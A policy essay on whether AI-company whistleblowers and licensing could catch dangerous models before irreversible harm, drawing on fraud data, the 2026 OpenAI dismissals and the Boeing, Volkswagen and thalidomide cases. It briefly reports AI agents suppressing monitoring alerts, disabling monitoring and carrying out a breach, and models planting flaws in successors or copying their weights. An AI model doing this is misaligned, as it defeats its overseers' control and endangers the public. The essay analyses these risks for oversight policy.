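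Healthcare may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards, so Dey and colleagues used a stronger test. Three appeals-court decisions had increased the potential rewards in only some parts of the country. In the affected districts, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average lawsuit for 36.5% longer, and somewhat more of the lawsuits ended in a settlement. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, officials would probably have dismissed more cases quickly. An earlier version of the study by Dyck and colleagues also found that rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits.

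Rewards may also lead employees to bypass their managers, who might be able to fix the problem sooner. In Iwasaki's (2025) theoretical model, internal reporting first rises as outside rewards grow, then falls, eventually to zero. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first. The two results are compatible if American rewards are still below the level at which internal reporting starts to fall.

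Rewards for whistleblowers work only under certain conditions. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) find that larger rewards require tougher punishment for people who knowingly make false reports. When retaliation is likely, a reward below a certain size produces no reports. Courts must also be accurate. Honest employees don't bother to report if courts demand too much proof, but when courts accept weak evidence, employees accuse innocent companies too, so companies gain nothing by behaving well.

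All this makes rewards hard to design for AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from the maximum SB 53 fine of $1 million, too little to offset the loss of $2 million in equity. The maximum EU fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue is $300 million, from which a whistleblower would receive $30 million to $90 million. But an employee who invented a danger and had a 2% chance of convincing the authority could expect at least $600,000, so the expected punishment for lying would have to exceed that to deter it.

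Under such a scheme, an insider who reports a danger that breaks no law gets no reward, because there is no fine. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for evidence that proves useful, such as a test result that a company had withheld. It would have to decide what counted as useful without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Why fraud may mislead

In a fraud, the company has usually broken a law and a victim has lost money, and an official can compare an employee's story with bank records. The staff of the invented company, however, disagree about whether their own test shows a real danger, and an employee who is unsure can easily find reasons to keep quiet. Dyck and colleagues note that many employees report fraud partly to avoid legal trouble for their own role in it. An employee who runs a lawful test doesn't have that motive. These differences suggest that v is lower for AI dangers than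 for fraud.

Other differences could make AI researchers more willing to speak up. A good AI researcher can probably find another job faster than a hospital billing clerk, and believes far more is at stake. Workplace safety is a closer comparison than fraud, because an employee can report a dangerous machine before it injures anyone. But safety inspectors have detailed standards for machines and can usually see the hazard themselves.

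All these studies also omit cases that nobody discovered. If another fraud stayed hidden for every one in Dyck and colleagues' sample, employees exposed 8.5% of all frauds instead of 17%. The public likewise hears about AI employees who spoke up but not about those who kept quiet. It also seldom hears about an employee who privately persuaded a manager to delay a release. The public record can therefore make insiders look either better or worse than they are.

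*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* infers underreporting from the quality of the complaints that people do file. If people report only the strongest cases when speaking is risky, a rise in the quality of complaints suggests that weaker ones have gone unreported. The study found that when unemployment rose by one percentage point, the share of harassment complaints that officials judged to have merit rose by 0.5% to 0.7%. An AI authority could watch for the same pattern. If it received only a few reports a year and nearly all proved serious, employees might be keeping quiet about anything less certain.

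### Public warnings by AI employees

In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024). The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, support a culture of open criticism, and provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. It also asked them not to retaliate against employees who go public if those routes fail.

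OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the company had already created an anonymous hotline and said it was removing some of the harsher language from its exit agreements.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify retaliation. The company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz summarises Aschenbrenner's account that he had written a critical memo and refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign, but warns that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI later said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure.

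Coxon's resignation in September 2026 reached a much larger audience. His post on X, which said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, drew more than 115 million views. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct". BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that lawmakers who rarely took part in AI debates had called for new rules.

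Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Giving up that equity in Anthropic probably made him more convincing, since he could say he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. A large reward could make an insider less convincing. Buccirossi and colleagues expect courts to demand stronger proof from witnesses who stand to gain from a conviction.

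But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners in future. The Right to Warn letter was also about conditions across the industry. Such warnings can change the politics of AI, but they give an authority no reason to stop a particular release. That some employees give them is therefore weak evidence that someone would report a hidden pathogen test, which would mean revealing confidential information.

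### Company speak-up policies

OpenAI was the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. That summer, insiders had objected that its nondisclosure agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such reports.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found OpenAI's policy general, with few specific protections. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company in any dispute over a report. Most staff can be dismissed at any time and could lose valuable future payouts. Anthropic was preparing to publish its own policy in late 2025. Alphabet and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same.

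Koch's organisation wants companies to go further and publish how many reports they receive and what happens to them. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer published its article. One AI company, which Koch would not name, responded with a legal demand that the campaign stop.

Good internal channels can solve problems early, and employees generally want to use them. But Buccirossi and colleagues show that when senior managers are themselves responsible for the wrongdoing, an internal channel can help them conceal it, because they learn who knows and can offer that person something in return for silence. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore advise against requiring employees to report internally first.

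Published figures would help employees judge the chance that raising a safety concern will lead to a change. If a company reported that staff had raised 40 concerns in a year and that 25 had led to changes, an employee could reasonably put that chance at more than 1%. Without such figures, employees have to rely on what happened to colleagues who spoke up.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

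OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct that included several violations, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

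The researchers say they acted within their jobs, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning understandable to humans. He says OpenAI objected that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material.
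- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, she says she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes.

In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to the news site *The Information*. They wrote that the way OpenAI had carried out and explained the dismissals was making staff "afraid to speak". They also feared OpenAI might use the case to restrict METR's access.

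The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss anyone who mishandles secrets, including safety staff, and privacy may limit what it can say about former employees. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague for outsiders to check, and two of the three accounts concern contact with outside safety groups. An independent investigator with access to the records could resolve the dispute without publishing them.

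The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is true, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they won't break it too. Suppose an employee with $2 million in equity used to think there was a 10% chance that speaking would get them fired and lose them the equity, and now thinks the chance is 30%. The expected loss rises from $200,000 to $600,000. If speaking has a 1% chance of preventing the harm, the employee must now value preventing it at $60 million, instead of $20 million, for speaking to be worth the risk.

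The effect could be worst for audits, which depend partly on staff answering questions truthfully. Employees will be less candid if they believe they can be fired for talking to an auditor. A company could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell an auditor, and by letting an outsider review the dismissal of any employee who had dealt with one.

### Rough values for k and v

The value of v depends on whom the employee tells. Telling a manager risks fairly little. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before going to the media. This describes people who eventually spoke, so it is weak evidence about those who never did. Still, 80% to 90% seems a reasonable guess for how often an AI employee who knows of a serious danger would tell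 someone inside the company.

Far fewer would go to an authority, because of the money at stake, gaps in legal protection and doubts about whether officials would act. The range of 20% to 50% for v is a guess based on little evidence, and strong protection or a trusted authority could raise v above 50%.

If k is between 50% and 70%, a manager would hear about 40% to 63% of dangerous models, and an authority about 10% to 35%. Both ranges are below the 80% in the first example, even before allowing for warnings that nobody acts on. Even the 40% catch rate assumed in the earlier examples looks optimistic. On these figures, reports to an authority would not reach 40%, and internal warnings would reach it only if managers acted in time in nearly two-thirds of cases or more. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, companies had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases, though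 employees whose managers listened had little reason to sue.

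## Can a warning arrive in time to prevent irreversible harm?

An insider can know of a danger but report it too late to prevent the harm. On the rough figures for k and v, an authority would learn of 10% to 35% of dangerous models. How many of those it could stop depends on t, the chance that someone acts on the warning in time.

A warning can take up to six steps. Someone inside the company notices the danger and usually reports it to a manager or through an internal channel. If that fails, the insider reports it outside the company. An official then has to believe the report, someone has to verify the danger, and an authority has to order the company to stop. The warning works only if all this happens before the harm becomes irreversible.

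Suppose the invented company will release its model 42 days after the pathogen test. The table shows a quick and a slow version of what could happen in between.

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | 1 day | 14 days |
| Trying internal channels | 7 days | 30 days |
| Going outside | 3 days | 21 days |
| Being believed | 2 days | 30 days |
| Verification | 10 days | 30 days |
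| Order to stop | 1 day | 60 days |
| Total | 24 days | 185 days |

Most of these numbers are guesses, but two have some basis. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give monthly updates to an employee who reports a concern through the internal channel, so an employee who waits for the first update may lose 30 days. As for the time needed for verification, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one of METR's standard evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. Repeating an experiment with human volunteers would probably take longer.

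The quick version ends 18 days before the release, and the slow one ends 143 days after it. Even a quick authority can be too late if the employee hesitates. An employee who reports outside the company at the start of week five leaves 14 days before the release, but the remaining steps take 16 days even in the quick version. To act in time, the authority would have to stop the release before finishing its check of the danger.

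### From delay to probability

Let m be the average delay between the test result and an order to stop, and W the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. If the warning is equally likely to succeed on any given day, however long it has already taken, the delay follows an exponential distribution, and

t = 1 − e^(−W/m).

Six weeks is about 1.5 months, so with an average delay of 12 months, t is 1 − e^(−1.5/12), or 12%. With an average delay of one month, t is 78%. The last column of the table multiplies t by the 10% to 35% of dangerous models that an authority would hear about.

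| Average delay | Chance of arriving within six weeks (t) | Share of all dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 95% | 10–33% |
| 1 month | 78% | 8–27% |
| 3 months | 39% | 4–14% |
| 6 months | 22% | 2–8% |
| 12 months | 12% | 1–4% |

The formula assumes that the release date is fixed and that every warning eventually leads to an order. But officials dismiss some true warnings, and a company that hears of a complaint might bring the release forward. The true values of t are therefore probably lower.

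The formula also overestimates the chance that a slow system will deliver a warning in time, because a report that must first pass through four other steps can't reach verification on its first day. Suppose the delay consists of six consecutive exponential steps with the same average length. If the total delay averages one month, the chance of arriving within six weeks rises from 78% to 88%. If it averages 12 months, the chance falls from 12% to about 1 in 7,700, because nearly every step would have to go unusually fast.

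### How long warnings take

The best data on delay come from fraud. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports that the median fraud in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2026 survey lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted less than six months, and 5% lasted more than five years. An exponential distribution with the same median fits these delays fairly well, predicting 29% under six months and 3% over five years. Under that distribution, only 8% of frauds would come to light within six weeks. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026), so the median reflects the speed of both tips and audits.

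Fraud is an imperfect guide to how long an AI warning would take. The survey measures time from the start of the fraud, which may be long before any honest employee suspects it, whereas the staff who ran the pathogen test knew the result at once. But the survey stops measuring at detection, when investigators have only begun their work.

The government's response to a tip adds to the delay. The False Claims Act gives the Justice Department at least 60 days to investigate a whistleblower's lawsuit before deciding whether to join it, and courts can extend this period. The Securities and Exchange Commission has no deadline for acting on a tip, and its investigations commonly take a year or more. Both agencies can act slowly because these cases mostly involve money.

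The Hugging Face breach shows how long officials took to act in one AI case. OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026, that its agents were responsible, so California's officials did not need an insider to tell them. The attorney general served a subpoena 71 days later, on September 30. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he sued on November 16 and asked a judge to order changes at the company. By then, 118 days had passed since the announcement, almost three times the invented company's six weeks, and no judge had yet ordered changes.

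The state might have moved faster if a release date had been approaching, but it had a complicated case to build and the attack was already over. The attack also shows how little time there can be to intervene. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. No whistleblower office could have received a report, checked it and obtained an order in that time. An insider could have prevented the attack only by warning about the weak controls beforehand, as some OpenAI staff did, and only if the person they told had acted.

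### What changes in the meantime

Developers release new frontier models quickly compared with these delays. METR added new models to its time-horizon page on 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026, or about once a month. These included GPT-5 in August 2025 and four of its successors by the following April, roughly one every two months. METR adds models after measuring them and skips some releases, so the dates only roughly reflect the release schedule. Even so, a warning that takes as long as California's lawsuit could easily concern a model that its developer has already replaced.

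Periods for outside testing are even shorter. The EU's Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days of access before release, and Trump's June executive order offers the government up to 30 days. Either is enough time to repeat an experiment if testers know at the start which one to repeat. If an insider tells them about the pathogen test three weeks into a four-week review, one standard evaluation could take all the remaining time.

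Models also become more capable while officials deliberate. METR measures capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow by a third in six weeks, double in the 118 days before California sued, and grow tenfold in a year. A tenfold increase does not mean ten times the danger, because time horizons measure ability at mostly software-related tasks. But officials can learn little about what a current model can do from evidence about a model that is a year old.

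Rapid improvement can also slow verification. In May 2026, METR warned that its tests at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has since needed harder tasks. An authority warned about a new ability may have to build a test for it before it can verify the warning.

### Points of no return

The six-week window applies only if the danger begins with the release. A company may lose the ability to undo a danger at any of at least four points, and three of them can come before release.

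| Point of no return | Can it come before public release? | Would a licence to release the model come in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the weights | No, this is the release | Yes |
| Someone steals the weights | Yes | Not if the theft comes before the review |
| The model does serious damage in internal use | Yes | No |
| The model helps build its successor | Yes | No, though a review of the successor might find the problem |

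Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible release, since nobody can recall the copies. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but a user who has already obtained a plan for a pathogen keeps it, so even a hosted release can do irreversible harm within days.

A model's weights could be stolen on any day after training. Once thieves have a copy, a warning can at best limit what they do with it, so the useful warning is one about weak security before the theft. Security staff can judge their employer against legal requirements. Kodama and Chen explain that signatories to the EU code must at least defend their weights against non-state attackers and insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to describe its own security practices and follow them.

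Internal use has no fixed deadline either, which changes the calculation. Suppose a serious accident is equally likely on any day and would take w months to happen on average. The chance that a warning arrives first is then

t = w / (w + m).

If w is three months, an average delay of one month gives a 75% chance of preventing the accident, and an average delay of 12 months gives a 20% chance. These figures assume the warning begins on the first day of internal use. If staff had already been using the model for two months when somebody ran the pathogen test, the accident might have happened before there was anything to report.

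The point at which harm becomes irreversible is hardest to locate when a model is used to build its successor, because that process happens over time. If a model has planted flaws in its successor, as Charnock and colleagues fear, the company can in principle go back to an earlier copy and retrain. But it would lose months of work and might fall behind its rivals. It would also have to know which changes to distrust and have reliable records of what the model had done. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

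AI already does much of this work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month delay now covers what used to be six months of development. Lifland and colleagues expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI systems will at some point in 2027 be good enough at research that a company would prefer them to the best human team. After that, fewer humans might be in a position to notice problems.

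Outsiders can see little of this process even when a company cooperates. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rivals. An official who received an insider's warning about the same subject would need the unredacted evidence to judge the warning.

A licence for release therefore covers one of the four points and comes too late for much of the danger at the other three. A licence for training or internal use could come earlier. An insider's warning could too, but somebody would need the power to act on it.

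### Who can stop a model

The hypothetical company's employee needs an authority that can order the company to stop the release, because only such an order gives officials more time. A fine makes the release less profitable, but the company may still think it worthwhile. A demand for information helps officials verify the danger but doesn't delay the release.

| Authority | Can it fine a company? | Can it demand information? | Can it stop a model? |
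|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | No | It receives required reports | No clear power |
| California Attorney General | Through a court | Yes, by subpoena | Only through a court |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, and it can test the model | Yes, on the EU market |
| US Federal Trade Commission | In some cases | Yes | Only if a practice is unfair or deceptive |
| US Commerce Department | For breaking export rules | Yes, about exports | In effect, by requiring an export licence |

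#### California

The attorney general has no clear mandate to act against a danger that breaks no law, so the lawsuit against OpenAI is important for establishing how far older laws reach. It relies on California's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. If the courts accept these claims, the attorney general could ask a judge to restrain dangerous conduct that SB 53 does not mention. Judges can issue temporary orders within days in an emergency, but they might hesitate to block a $500 million release because of one small, disputed test.

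The fines in the case are minor by comparison. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI admitted as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total about $400,000. A court may count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the conduct.

The public would find it hard to tell whether officials were responding to warnings. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. This protects secrets and the people who file the reports, but it also means a journalist can't use a records request to find out that an official failed to act on a warning for two months.

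California may soon have stronger powers. Recommendations that Governor Newsom released on November 18 would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to show that they can shut their models down. The cap would be the first state power aimed directly at the hardest point of no return.

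Some of the recommendations would save time. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Fifteen days is more than a third of the invented company's six weeks. The proposals would also protect contractors and former employees who report dangers. But the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system, so officials might first have to ask it to act and wait for an answer. All of this needs legislation, and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

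#### Europe

The European Commission has had the clearest legal power since August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could use up some of the six weeks.

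These powers apply only to the European market, so the Commission could not stop the invented company from launching only in the United States. Withdrawing the model from Europe would not end its internal use in California, and a recall would do little about weights that others had already copied. An order from the Commission would matter most for a hosted model, or for a company unwilling to launch without access to the European market.

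#### The US government

Merken and Scarcella write that, under general laws, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresented its model's safety, for instance by concealing known security weaknesses. They add that if an AI system committed a crime on its own, the Justice Department could argue that its developer had recklessly or knowingly allowed it. Neither of these general powers fits the pathogen test well, because the company may have made no false claim and nobody has committed a crime. In LawAI's view, no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks of this kind.

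The Commerce Department is the exception. Its export order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models immediately, so the last of the six steps can take only hours. But the law behind the order concerns foreign access, so a company that could separate its American customers from foreign ones might keep serving the Americans.

The company's own managers can act faster than any of these authorities because they can postpone a release without a statute or a judge, as OpenAI did when it decided to halt a rollout in September. An employee may therefore achieve more by persuading a manager in week one than by reaching the right official in week five.

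### False alarms

An authority that acts quickly will sometimes stop safe models. Suppose 1% of models are dangerous. Insiders report 30% of the dangerous ones to an authority, along with 3% of the safe ones, because a test misled them or they misread the result. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a reported model really is dangerous:

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.03) ≈ 9%.

Of 1,000 models, insiders would report 3 dangerous ones and about 30 safe ones. Insiders are ten times as likely to report a dangerous model as a safe one, but safe models are so much more common that false alarms outnumber true ones by about ten to one.

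Because few reports are true, officials may doubt the next one. An official who has handled seven reports has about an even chance of having seen no true ones, and could reasonably start to treat every report as routine.

Acting on the reports can still be worthwhile. If a 30-day pause costs $1 billion, pausing all 33 models costs $33 billion. If government testers confirm the danger in half of the truly dangerous models, the pauses stop 1.5 dangerous models on average, which is worthwhile if each would have done more than $22 billion of harm. If only 0.1% of models were dangerous, each would have to do more than about $200 billion of harm for the pauses to be worthwhile. A pandemic could cost far more than either amount, while many cyberattacks would cost less. The case for a pause after a weak report is therefore much stronger when the report concerns a pathogen.

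Triage can reduce this burden. On the day a report arrives, an office could ask whether the insider has seen the evidence personally, how bad the harm could be, and when it would become irreversible. Officials would examine a credible report about model weights due for publication on Friday before a better-documented one about a flaw the company can repair next month. With stakes this high, they should use triage to decide which reports to examine first, not to discard weak ones, because they could discard one of the three true reports.

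Officials also need technical staff who can tell a sound experiment from a bad one. LawAI wants the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to have specialist expertise and to work closely together. That is starting to happen. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study by Ziosi and colleagues, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. A specialist could see within hours that the invented company's control group was too small, or that its result was large enough to matter anyway. An official without that knowledge would have to commission advice, which might take weeks.

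A third reply is a short automatic hold, which would postpone a release for perhaps three days as soon as an insider with direct access submitted documents showing a serious danger. This smaller version of a stop order would halt the release before the evidence was verified. The employee who reported outside the company at the start of week five, with 14 days left, would need about six days to find the right office, persuade an official that the report qualified, and trigger the hold.

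If the cost of a pause is proportional to its length, holding all 33 models for three days costs $3.3 billion. Suppose the company's documents are enough to clear 20 of the 30 safe models in that time. Extending the hold to 30 days for the remaining 13 costs another $11.7 billion. The total is $15 billion, compared with $33 billion for holding all 33 models for 30 days, and the three dangerous models stay on hold the whole time.

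A hold could let one disgruntled employee, or a rival who has recruited one, delay a launch. To limit this risk, the law could allow only one automatic hold per model, require officials to justify any extension, and punish anyone who knowingly submits false evidence. Honest mistakes should carry no penalty, since most reports will be mistaken. A hold on release would not address theft or internal use, so a law aimed at those dangers would also need to let officials restrict access to the model inside the company.

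### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms have no single point of no return, so a slow warning can still prevent most of the damage. Suppose a harm accumulates evenly over five years, and the delay before someone stops it is exponentially distributed with an average of 12 months. The warning then prevents about 80% of the harm on average. The same delay gave only a 12% chance of stopping a release within six weeks.

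Losses from fraud show the value of an early warning. In the 2026 survey, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that ran more than five years. The delay may not have caused the whole difference, because bigger frauds may be harder to detect, but many schemes take more money each month they continue.

Several dangers from AI could develop gradually. A chatbot might make vulnerable users more and more dependent on it, or a company might weaken its monitoring a little with each new model. Eight states are already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harmed children and misled adults, and OpenAI denies that it neglected their safety. An employee with access to months of user data could notice such a pattern long before a court did. A licensing review might miss it because the harm would not yet exist when the reviewer tested the model.

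Reliance on AI to do AI research also grows slowly at first. Staff can see from month to month how many changes a human still checks, and they could give a warning while the company could still reverse course. But this harm may speed up as it grows, so a delay that is acceptable now could be too long a year later.

SB 53 gives employees the least protection when they warn of some of these gradual harms, because a danger that breaks no law meets its threshold only if a single incident could cause enough damage. The EU's code is broader in one respect, because it requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. An employee in Europe could report that a company had ignored that risk, and the Commission would have time to investigate before most of the harm was done.

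## Do licences uncover what companies hide?

On the earlier estimates, insiders would stop at most a third of dangerous models even if officials acted on their reports within two weeks. Licensing would have to catch much of the rest. The first worked example assumed that it would catch half of them (d = 50%), but the United States has never licensed frontier models, so it has no record from which to measure d. Other industries have had both approval and insiders for decades.

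### The Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in the United States. For Boeing aircraft, the FAA delegates much of the checking to Boeing employees, called "authorised representatives", who act on the agency's behalf. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s and handled differently, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

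The most complete official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification complied with the rules. However, the report's dates come largely from Boeing's own documents.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing staff repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives knew of it, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

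Other warnings stayed inside Boeing. In 2015 a representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised the problem of faulty readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. Colleagues dismissed both concerns. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with options on 191 more.

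One part of the FAA had information about MCAS that another part needed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing has admitted that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. But JD Supra notes that other Boeing staff disclosed the wider role of MCAS to different FAA officials, who were judging whether the plane was airworthy.

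The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash and more than six years after the simulator test. China, the EU and Canada had already grounded it.

The FAA delegated review work to Boeing's representatives, which put them in much the same position as any other employee with a secret. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39% of those who answered felt undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. In a draft survey of the FAA's own staff from 2020, 49% of those who responded believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed. An AI licensing authority would need to protect its own insiders as well as those at the companies.

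The committee also concluded that some of the representatives' silence did not break FAA rules, and that Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result. A licence application that omits a bad result may therefore be legal unless the law requires applicants to submit every result.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A car maker also needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. Around 2006, Volkswagen engineers realised that a new diesel engine could not satisfy customers and also meet stricter American emissions limits. They planned software that would recognise the EPA's laboratory test and turn on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

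Volkswagen's applications did not mention the software, and the EPA approved the cars year after year. About 590,000 were sold in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that some engineers had objected to the software internally and that supervisors had overruled them.

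Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests from West Virginia University. Automotive Fleet reports that Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year afterwards, the company gave regulators false explanations.

The EPA and its Californian counterpart then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models until the company explained the difference. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and told Californian officials that the cars controlled emissions differently during tests. The company confessed in early September, and the EPA announced the violation on September 18. The EPA also said it would not certify the 2016 diesels, which halted their sale (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

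The approval test did not detect Volkswagen's emissions cheating during about seven years of sales. The power to refuse approval worked much better after someone outside the company measured the cars' emissions under realistic conditions, because Volkswagen then had to explain the results before it could sell new models.

### Thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The drug was already a popular sedative in Europe. The law then allowed a company to start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found the application inadequate. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, thought the evidence of safety was too thin and asked for more. Each new submission restarted the 60 days.

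In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for months. The application had not mentioned nerve damage, and she suspected the company had known about it. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which the company could not provide.

Nobody at Richardson-Merrell seems to have known at this stage that thalidomide caused birth defects, so protecting whistleblowers there would have achieved little. In November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. Richardson-Merrell abandoned its American application the following March. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

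Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market for 14 months without discovering its worst danger, which was birth defects. A standard animal test might not have revealed them, since the drug does not usually cause the same defects in rats. The evidence came from families in countries that had allowed the drug. American regulators licensing a new AI model could not count on similar evidence if the company planned to release the model everywhere at once.

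The law at the time also did not require approval for trials, and Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for that purpose. A licence for releasing an AI model could similarly fail to cover internal use and early access for business partners.

### The Millstone nuclear plant

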